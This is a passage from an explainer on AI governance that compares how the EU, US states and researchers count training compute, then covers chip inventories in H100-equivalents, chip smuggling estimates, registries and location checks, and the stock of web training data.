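Epoch AI objects that compute rules usually count only the student model's training run, although the teacher model largely determines what the student can learn. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute, as do Erben and colleagues, who explain that nobody has a reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into a share of the teacher's compute. If a developer uses one teacher for twenty students, counting all of the teacher's compute toward each student seems excessive, but any smaller share would be arbitrary.

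The exclusion does less harm if the teacher model is also on the market, because the provider of a teacher above the threshold has separate duties for that model. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a teacher that the company never releases. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. That might cover an unreleased teacher, but the Commission doesn't list this case among its examples.

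#### Synthetic data

The Commission disagrees most clearly with Erben and colleagues about synthetic text. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including compute spent on text that the developer later rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. However, the Commission excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Auditors may find it hard to distinguish rejected samples from failed experiments, because a developer that generated ten batches and used one could describe the other nine as failures.

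Erben and colleagues would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text. They argue that such text is like text written by people, because any developer could train on it and it doesn't depend on the state of the model in training. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. They acknowledge that their position conflicts with the AI Act's recital, which includes synthetic data generation. Part of the disagreement is legal, since the Commission has to interpret the Act as written, whereas Erben and colleagues could ask what a good rule would be.

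Generating synthetic data can take substantial compute. The developer of phi-4, a small language model, used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to generate the model's synthetic training data. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

Industry objects that companies cannot isolate the compute behind synthetic data. The objection is strongest for text that a company did not generate itself. Erben and colleagues point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. The Commission partly accepts the objection and exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since companies may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. But private synthetic data from an outside supplier still counts, even though the buyer may not know the size of the model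 that produced it or how much text the supplier discarded.

The objection is much weaker for data that a company makes itself. The estimate requires only the model's active parameters, which the company knows, and the number of tokens generated, which it can log. Chips that generate training data may also serve customers, but logging tokens by purpose would separate the two uses. Preparing data with models is less clear-cut. Epoch AI notes that developers now use models to filter text, add reasoning steps to mathematics problems, and build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that existing rules don't neatly cover this work.

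#### Text or probabilities

In many forms of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, rather than from finished text. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's compute for this kind of distillation, although they exclude it for synthetic text. They describe the probabilities as tailored to the model in training. That is true when the teacher responds to the student's own outputs. But when a fixed teacher processes a fixed set of documents, its probabilities are the same for every student. A developer could store and reuse them like synthetic text, so by the study's own reasoning the compute used to produce them should be excluded too. The study's annex lists distillation as an unresolved challenge.

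### Auxiliary models

Erben and colleagues work through the case of Tülu 405B in detail. The Allen Institute for AI made this model by further training Llama 3.1 405B. The institute used direct preference optimisation, a method for teaching a model which of two answers people would prefer. The model itself and other models answered a set of prompts, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the institute paired better answers with worse ones. During training, a program compared the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of it gave to the answers in each pair, and adjusted the model to favour the better answer.

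Erben and colleagues count the training and the frozen copy's computation, because the copy's probabilities are useful only for this model. They exclude the answers and grades as reusable data. The frozen copy adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the total for about 150 million tokens is

8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/80,000 of the compute that had already gone into the model. It raised the average score on the institute's tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

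Some of the excluded answers came from the model itself, so they did depend on its state. Erben and colleagues count self-play toward the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, because the positions would lose much of their value if used to train another model. A language model's answers would probably keep more of their value for that purpose, but the difference is one of degree, and they don't set a cut-off. Reinforcement learning for reasoning looks closer to the AlphaGo Zero case, so counting the attempts the model generates would fit their test.

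The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and other auxiliary models. It doesn't exclude the compute used to run them, so under its general rule a company should apparently count the operations a reward model uses to score outputs. Erben and colleagues likewise count only the compute used to run an auxiliary model if that model stays fixed. They also count the compute used to train it if it and the main model improve each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and the other learns to spot fakes.

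Epoch AI regards the omission of reward models from training compute counts as a gap. A developer may generate and assess millions of responses to build a reward model, and the quality of that model determines how much the main model learns. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let a company certify that its unreported items add up to less than 20 per cent of its total compute, though a regulator could still ask for details. They consider this safe because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, but it is less safe when a company is near a threshold. A company that reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and omits almost 20 per cent of the true total could have used nearly 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed a threshold of 10^25.

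### Abandoned experiments

The Frontier Model Forum excludes compute used to train discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare abandoned branches to earlier published research, which also helps a developer without becoming part of its model. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method.

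The argument for counting experiments is that developers run them to make the final model better. Meta, for example, used small training runs to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that spends heavily on research may need less compute in its final run, so a rule that counts only that run could rank it below a less efficient competitor with a weaker model.

Counting experiments toward a model's training compute requires deciding when the project began and which experiments belonged to it. Large developers work on several models at once, and the results of one experiment may help all of them. If each model's total includes all of the experiment's compute, the totals overlap. If the developer divides that compute between models, it can choose a division that keeps each of them under a threshold. For a threshold on individual models, excluding experiments therefore seems more workable,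 provided that the developer doesn't reuse the experiments' parameters or data. Experimental compute fits better in a total for the whole organisation.

The Commission's wording also leaves open how to treat automated research. If an AI agent runs experiments and uses the results to set up the final training run, the lessons have not passed through a human, so on a literal reading the exclusion wouldn't apply.

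### One project under different rules

An invented project shows how far the totals can diverge. A developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and writes 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which the developer keeps private. This takes

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones:

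6 × (30 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

It also spends 10^25 FLOP on experiments that it abandons.

| Rule | What counts | Student's total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues | Student's training | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | Student's training and synthetic text | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Whole project | Student, synthetic text, teacher and experiments | 4.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

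Counting the whole project gives a total more than four times the EU's higher threshold, while the Commission's own rule gives less than a third of it. The total is below the American threshold of 10^26 under every rule.

Small changes to the project can also move the total across the EU's threshold. Suppose the developer keeps only one in ten of the tokens that the teacher writes. To get 2 trillion tokens, it must generate 20 trillion, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the student's total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would still count 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

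Or suppose the developer creates the student by cutting down the teacher, so that training begins with some of the teacher's parameters. The Commission requires companies to include the compute used to train any parameters they reuse, so the total becomes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore counts if the student inherits its parameters but not if the student learns from its text, even though the two students might have similar abilities.

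If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all 12 trillion tokens instead of from synthetic text, running the teacher takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would then count 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times their total for the original project.

### When another company modifies the model

All of this assumes that one developer does the work. The European Commission treats as part of the same model anything a company does to its own model after the main pre-training run begins, before or after release. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, which the Commission takes as a sign of a significant change.

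The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would cover minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach one-third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The substitute is usually stricter. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one-third of the actual compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the substitute. When a developer publishes its training compute, its customers can therefore use more compute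 to modify the model before reaching the limit.

A company that passes the test needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

Under the one-third rule, a model can exceed the EU's higher threshold without any provider having to treat it as above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The first company's own model is below it, and the second company doesn't become a provider because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute, less than one third. If the first company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission.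 The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it finds out about it.

It may also be unclear who made a modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The Commission decides these cases individually and suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor.

New York's test counts only the developer's own compute, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would not become a frontier developer.

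### Double counting

Reuse can also make the totals for different models overlap. Suppose a company trains a base model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and makes ten products from it, each with a further 10^24 FLOP of training. Each product has a cumulative total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ten totals add up to 2.1 × 10^26, but the company performed only 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Each total is correct for assessing a single model, but adding them together would overstate the company's training compute sevenfold.

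Compute used to generate synthetic data can also be counted more than once. If a company trains five student models on one private synthetic dataset, the European Commission's rule adds all the compute used to generate that dataset to each student's total, although the company generated it only once.

An accountant can avoid double counting within one model by listing each run that contributed to it once. If the model was made by merging two models that share a base, the base's training is counted only once. For the company's total, the accountant lists every run the company performed, whichever models it contributed to. Neither total can be calculated from the other without a record of which runs contributed to which models.

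The Commission defines a model broadly enough to include later development by the same company, but it doesn't explain whether to add up the compute for versions developed in parallel. A company might train a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and develop ten versions from it, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP for each. Each version would have a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the base model and all ten additions together would come to 1.1 × 10^25. Counting each version separately makes more sense, because no version benefits from more than 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

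To reduce the number of reports, the Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The forum argues that assessing every version would be very expensive and would provide little extra information. However, the developer could use its own criteria to decide which version is best. A version with a lower average score may still be the most dangerous in one field, and the forum lets the developer decide whether to report it too.

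### Exemptions for safety work and open models

Some training is meant to make a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. If this training counts toward a compute threshold, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Exempting it would remove that incentive.

Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose. Safety training is often hard to separate from capability training. Preference training, for example, can make a model more helpful as well as less harmful, so a developer could label much of its post-training as safety work. Exempting safety training may also bring little benefit. The preference training for Tülu 405B took about one twenty-thousandth of the EU's higher threshold, so counting it would affect almost no one. If safety training began to use a large share of a model's compute, the case for an exemption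 would be stronger, but developers would also be more tempted to mislabel other work as safety training.

The European Commission exempts compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because purely diagnostic work doesn't improve the model's capabilities. Whether work improves capabilities is easier to check than a developer's motive, and the exemption leaves companies free to test as much as they like. If a developer then trains the model on the results, that training counts.

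One issue is whether a developer who builds on an open model should have to count the compute someone else used to train it. The developer didn't pay for that compute and may be unable to verify the figure, but the new model still benefits from it. An exemption would also let a company publish a base model, build a stronger one on top, and report only the additional compute. The Commission makes no exception for open parameters, and the one-third rule already protects companies that make small changes to them.

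The other issue is whether developers of open models should have lighter duties. Under the AI Act, they need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and the developer doesn't charge for it, so models with research-only licences don't qualify. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, as the Commission notes, releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind them.

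None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so the compute count can determine whether an open developer gets them. If the developer in the invented project released its student under a qualifying licence, it could use the exemptions, because the student's count would be 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had made the student by cutting down the teacher, the count would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the student would be presumed to have systemic risk. The developer would then lose the exemptions unless it successfully contested the classification.

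## Taking an inventory of available compute

Training compute measures how much computation a developer has used, or plans to use, to train a model. A regulator who wants to know how much more computation a company or country could do needs a compute inventory, which is a count of the AI chips that the company or country has, and therefore of its available compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to try to keep China's inventory small.

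To take an inventory of available compute, one counts the chips of each type, converts the counts to a common unit, and multiplies by the time the chips are available and by a realistic utilisation rate.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The number of chips is a poor measure of compute, because a new chip can be eight times as fast as one from 2020. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated sales from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. These speeds are for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers often also quote a speed twice as high for a mode that skips zeros, and using that speed for a chip by mistake would double its H100-equivalents.

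The ratios below come from Epoch AI's database and two of its other publications, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2.5 |

The number format usually makes little difference to these ratios, because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits. The A100, for example, also counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic. But some chips have no fast 8-bit format. A chip that ran at 989 trillion FLOP/s in both formats would count as one H100-equivalent for 16-bit work and half of one for 8-bit work.

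Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. That may be fair for pre-training, but when a model generates text, the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory, and this often limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. Epoch AI now has a separate index for inference, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to its overview page *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore improved much more for running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest, and an inventory meant to show how many agents a company could run needs different conversion ratios from one meant for training.

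### The balance for one year

Like any stock account, an inventory should balance:

opening stock + purchases + rentals − retirements − failures − transfers = closing stock

The invented company below starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and ends it with 1,300,000.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 1,000,000 |
| Purchases, once installed | + 330,000 |
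| Rentals, new contracts less expired ones | + 80,000 |
| Retirements | − 60,000 |
| Failures beyond repair | − 20,000 |
| Transfers, chips sold or rented to others | − 30,000 |
| Closing stock, 31 December | 1,300,000 |

An auditor would want the same table in numbers of chips, because a total in H100-equivalents doesn't show how many chips there are. If all the retired chips were A100s, a drop of 60,000 H100-equivalents means the company switched off about 190,000 chips.

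If the stock grew steadily, the average over the year was 1,150,000. To turn this into operations, one multiplies by the H100's speed, the number of seconds in a year and the utilisation. At the 16-bit speed and 35 per cent utilisation, the year yields

(1.15 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would take 0.8 per cent of the fleet's capacity for the year, or about 70 hours of the whole fleet. A developer would more likely use part of the fleet for longer. About 37,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of the closing stock, could complete the run in 90 days. An inventory with an unexplained gap of that size therefore can't rule out an undeclared run above the threshold.

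The choice of 35 per cent has a large effect on the total. Across the 20 to 60 per cent range that the JRC study gives for language models, the same fleet yields from 7 × 10^27 to 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Meta's Llama Team achieved about 36 per cent, allowing for downtime, but that was a single well-run project, and a company that uses many of its chips to serve customers would probably achieve less. The timing of deliveries matters less. The total would be 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP if all the net growth had arrived on 1 January, and 1.1 × 10^28 if it had arrived on 31 December.

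The precision must also stay the same from year to year. If the company did all its work in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the yield would double to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP with no new chips.

#### Owned chips and usable chips

A rented chip can reasonably be attributed to either its owner or the company using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An inventory of owned chips should list these under xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and an inventory of usable chips should list them under Anthropic. Adding SpaceX's owned chips to Anthropic's usable chips would count the Colossus 1 chips twice.

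When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, it is less obvious which of the two "has" the chips. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts. It includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, and excludes them for OpenAI, which did not pay for them. The choice changes the estimates by 10 to 25 per cent. For governance, it would be better to assign each chip to whoever can decide what it runs, because a developer can't move a chip from inference to training if it doesn't control it. This rule would probably lower Anthropic's figure.

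### Failures, working life and idle time

Additions to an inventory appear on invoices and rental contracts, but deductions are harder to document. The best-known evidence on failures comes from the Llama Team, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, the team would have lost chips at a rate of 17 per cent a year. The JRC study expects one hardware failure every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is almost the same rate, possibly because the study extrapolates from the Llama figures.

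Both figures overstate permanent losses, because cables, network switches and software also cause interruptions, and technicians can restart or repair many faulty chips. It seems best to treat 17 per cent as a rough ceiling. The 2 per cent in the example above is an assumption, and a real inventory should use the company's own records of chips scrapped or returned to the manufacturer. It should list chips under repair separately, since they are still in stock but provide no compute.

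In the methodology for its sales data, Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years, but describes exact figures as controversial. Its estimates of world compute don't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable because the stock is growing so quickly. If cumulative sales triple every year, chips more than three years old make up only 4 per cent of the total. But for a company whose cumulative purchases grow by 30 per cent a year, the share is 46 per cent, and an inventory that didn't subtract retired chips would soon be badly wrong.

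Chips also sit idle, first while waiting to be installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this wait was about three months, although by late 2025 it had cut it to weeks. Once running, chips lose more time to maintenance, restarts and gaps between jobs. Companies publish very little about these losses across a whole fleet. The Llama Team's low downtime was for one large run, when engineers had a strong incentive to keep the chips busy.

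Idle hardware still counts as stock, and an accountant should deduct idle time from the available hours only once. A utilisation figure averaged over all hours, including idle ones, already accounts for it.

### How much compute the world has

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The 4 million difference between these estimates is more than twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

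| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| World | About 20 million | Chips sold |
| World | About 12 to 16 million | Chips in operation |
| Google | About 5 million | Chips owned, before installation delay |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | Chips owned, before installation delay |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Chips used, nearly all rented |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Chips used, nearly all rented |
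| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Chips used |

These rows overlap, since Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by splitting the company's reported revenue from AI computing between chip models, with the help of comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. The price estimates are the method's weak point. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it would be about 5 million.

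Epoch AI compares its model with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by that October, not counting China. The model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but a Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s, so the model's total is about 7 per cent low in H100-equivalents. That is close, but the comparison is not an independent test, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to his figures. For most chips, the top of the 90 per cent interval is roughly twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's chips.

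It sometimes estimates a single company's compute by two independent methods. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, disclosed power capacity gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The same methods give 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

The stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. If the stock continued to grow at the 2.6-fold annual rate mentioned earlier, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, so it is not a suitable starting figure for an inventory.

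Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself.

The number of chips in one place also matters for large training runs. The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 set a record of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, so at that pace the record would reach nearly 1.5 million by December 2026. SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million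 at Colossus 2. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Epoch AI has also been building an inventory site by site. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Outsiders therefore know roughly how many chips exist, but they know where fewer than half of them are.

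### Chips missing from the record

When a chip burns out, the world's stock of working chips shrinks. Reselling a chip, renting it out through a middleman or smuggling it leaves the world total unchanged, but the inventory then overstates one holder's compute and understates another's.

#### Resale

When chips are lawfully resold, the seller's recorded transfer should match the buyer's recorded purchase, so an auditor with access to both accounts can find a missing entry. If the buyer keeps no account or no longer exists, the auditor can trace the chips only as far as the seller, and smugglers rely on this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on the usual pattern. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the chips,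 relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but a third of China's, so an error in the estimate has little effect on a global inventory but a large effect on China's. At 35 per cent utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents yield about 7 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for some seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

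The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving about 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, giving about 700,000.

The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that total, and neither is firmly established. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025. Nvidia's own inspections found only about 86,000 at its sites. An inventory is useful for finding a gap like this, but it can't show where the other 50,000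 chips went. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

The detection rate is even more uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, but its range runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the estimate. The lower rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one.

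Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's, but they support it less than they seem to because all three share many assumptions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also modelled its grey-market calculation on the think tank's work.

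Trade statistics offer a more independent check on smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap may have causes other than smuggling, and it covers only one route, but it makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe.

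#### Rental through intermediaries

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet. US rules generally allowed this use when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026. Even a perfect record of chip locations would not reveal it, because the chips are where they should be and the record would not identify their users. For example, a Chinese company could rent chips through a reseller registered in Singapore, and the data centre's records might show only the reseller. No estimate of this use is as detailed as the estimates of smuggling.

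The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules. According to *US Congress Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips the operator already has. To comply, operators will have to know who ultimately controls their customers, so this part of the inventory now depends on how well they check them.

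### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would make the inventory a standing record. The registry that Sastry and colleagues propose could hold one entry per chip, listing the chip's serial number, type, owner, location and condition. The manufacturer would open the entry at the first sale, and each later owner would report a resale, move or retirement. Anyone could then calculate a company's closing stock from the entries and compare it with an on-site count.

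The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is the closest current legislation comes to a compute inventory. The June 2026 version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each advanced AI chip sent abroad, and make exporters and others in the supply chain provide the information. It would also require every such chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it.

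This would fall far short of a world registry. The bill exempts chips inside the United States, where 72 per cent of recent AI compute has gone, and it doesn't reach the chips that China makes for itself. A "mechanism" need not be electronic, since the bill accepts periodic inspections. It also accepts regular statements from US companies that all their chips are accounted for, provided the companies keep secure control of the chips from operation to disposal. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, much of the record for chips abroad could consist of their own statements.

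#### How a location check works

The bill also accepts remote checks. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can't be farther away than

maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

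If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer.

In this check, a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, disconnected or in another country. Auditors would need to investigate unresponsive chips in person, and many of these would only have failed, since failures are common in large clusters. The method also assumes that nobody can extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's replies.

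On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, although Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. This is under 2 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The software infers chips' locations from server data and communication delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

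Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The cryptographic identity check in Fleet Intelligence covers Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but apparently not Hopper chips, which smugglers have also moved in large numbers.

#### Where the legislation stands

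The Chip Security Act is not yet law. It was introduced in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three in the final bill. The measures changed little in the negotiations, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

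Under the June text, the Commerce Department has 210 days after enactment to report on which mechanisms would work and a year to issue a final rule. If the final bill keeps that timetable and becomes law in December 2026, the tracking requirement for exported chips would arrive around the end of 2027. The department could also waive the requirement if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and that certain other conditions applied.

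## Estimating the stock of high-quality training data

An inventory of data is far less certain than an inventory of chips. Estimates of how much suitable text exists in the world span a factor of ten, depending on how developers turn web pages into training text and which text they consider good enough. A developer can, however, count the text it holds exactly. For example, *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on Metis-1.6, gives the size of that model's pre-training data as 804,755,808,835 tokens.

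### From web pages to tokens

Most open text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. A developer then extracts the main text from each page's code, filters out spam and unwanted languages, removes duplicates, and selects the text that scores well on a measure of quality. The developer should also check that it may lawfully use the text.

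Few developers publish how much text remains after each processing step. The Allen Institute for AI does so in *Olmo 3* (2025), as does the Chinese company Meituan in *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset of 2 trillion tokens. Both developers kept only the English text from Common Crawl.

| Dataset | Step | Documents left (billions) | Share surviving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
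| Olmo 3 | Raw documents | 252.6 | |
| | Rule-based filters, including language | 38.8 | 15% |
| | Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 33% |
| | Removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 77% |
| | Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 99% |
| CuraWeb | Raw documents | 184.9 | |
| | Removal of exact copies | 41.4 | 22% |
| | Removal of spam and adult sites | 39.1 | 94% |
| | Rule-based filters | 34.2 | 87% |
| | Filtering by a quality model | 23.2 | 68% |
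| | Removal of near-copies | 8.0 | 34% |
| | Removal of pages with nearly the same meaning | 6.4 | 81% |

Just under 4 per cent of the documents survive in each case, but the two totals aren't equivalent. The Allen Institute's 9.7 billion documents, which hold about 8.1 trillion tokens, had not yet gone through quality selection. Its final training mix drew on only 3.15 billion of them, or 1.2 per cent of the original number. The share of documents lost at each step also depends on the order of the steps. Li and colleagues removed exact copies first and lost 78 per cent of their documents, whereas the Allen Institute filtered first and then lost 67 per cent of the remainder to the same step. Anyone who applies one pipeline's survival rate to another may therefore count the same loss twice.

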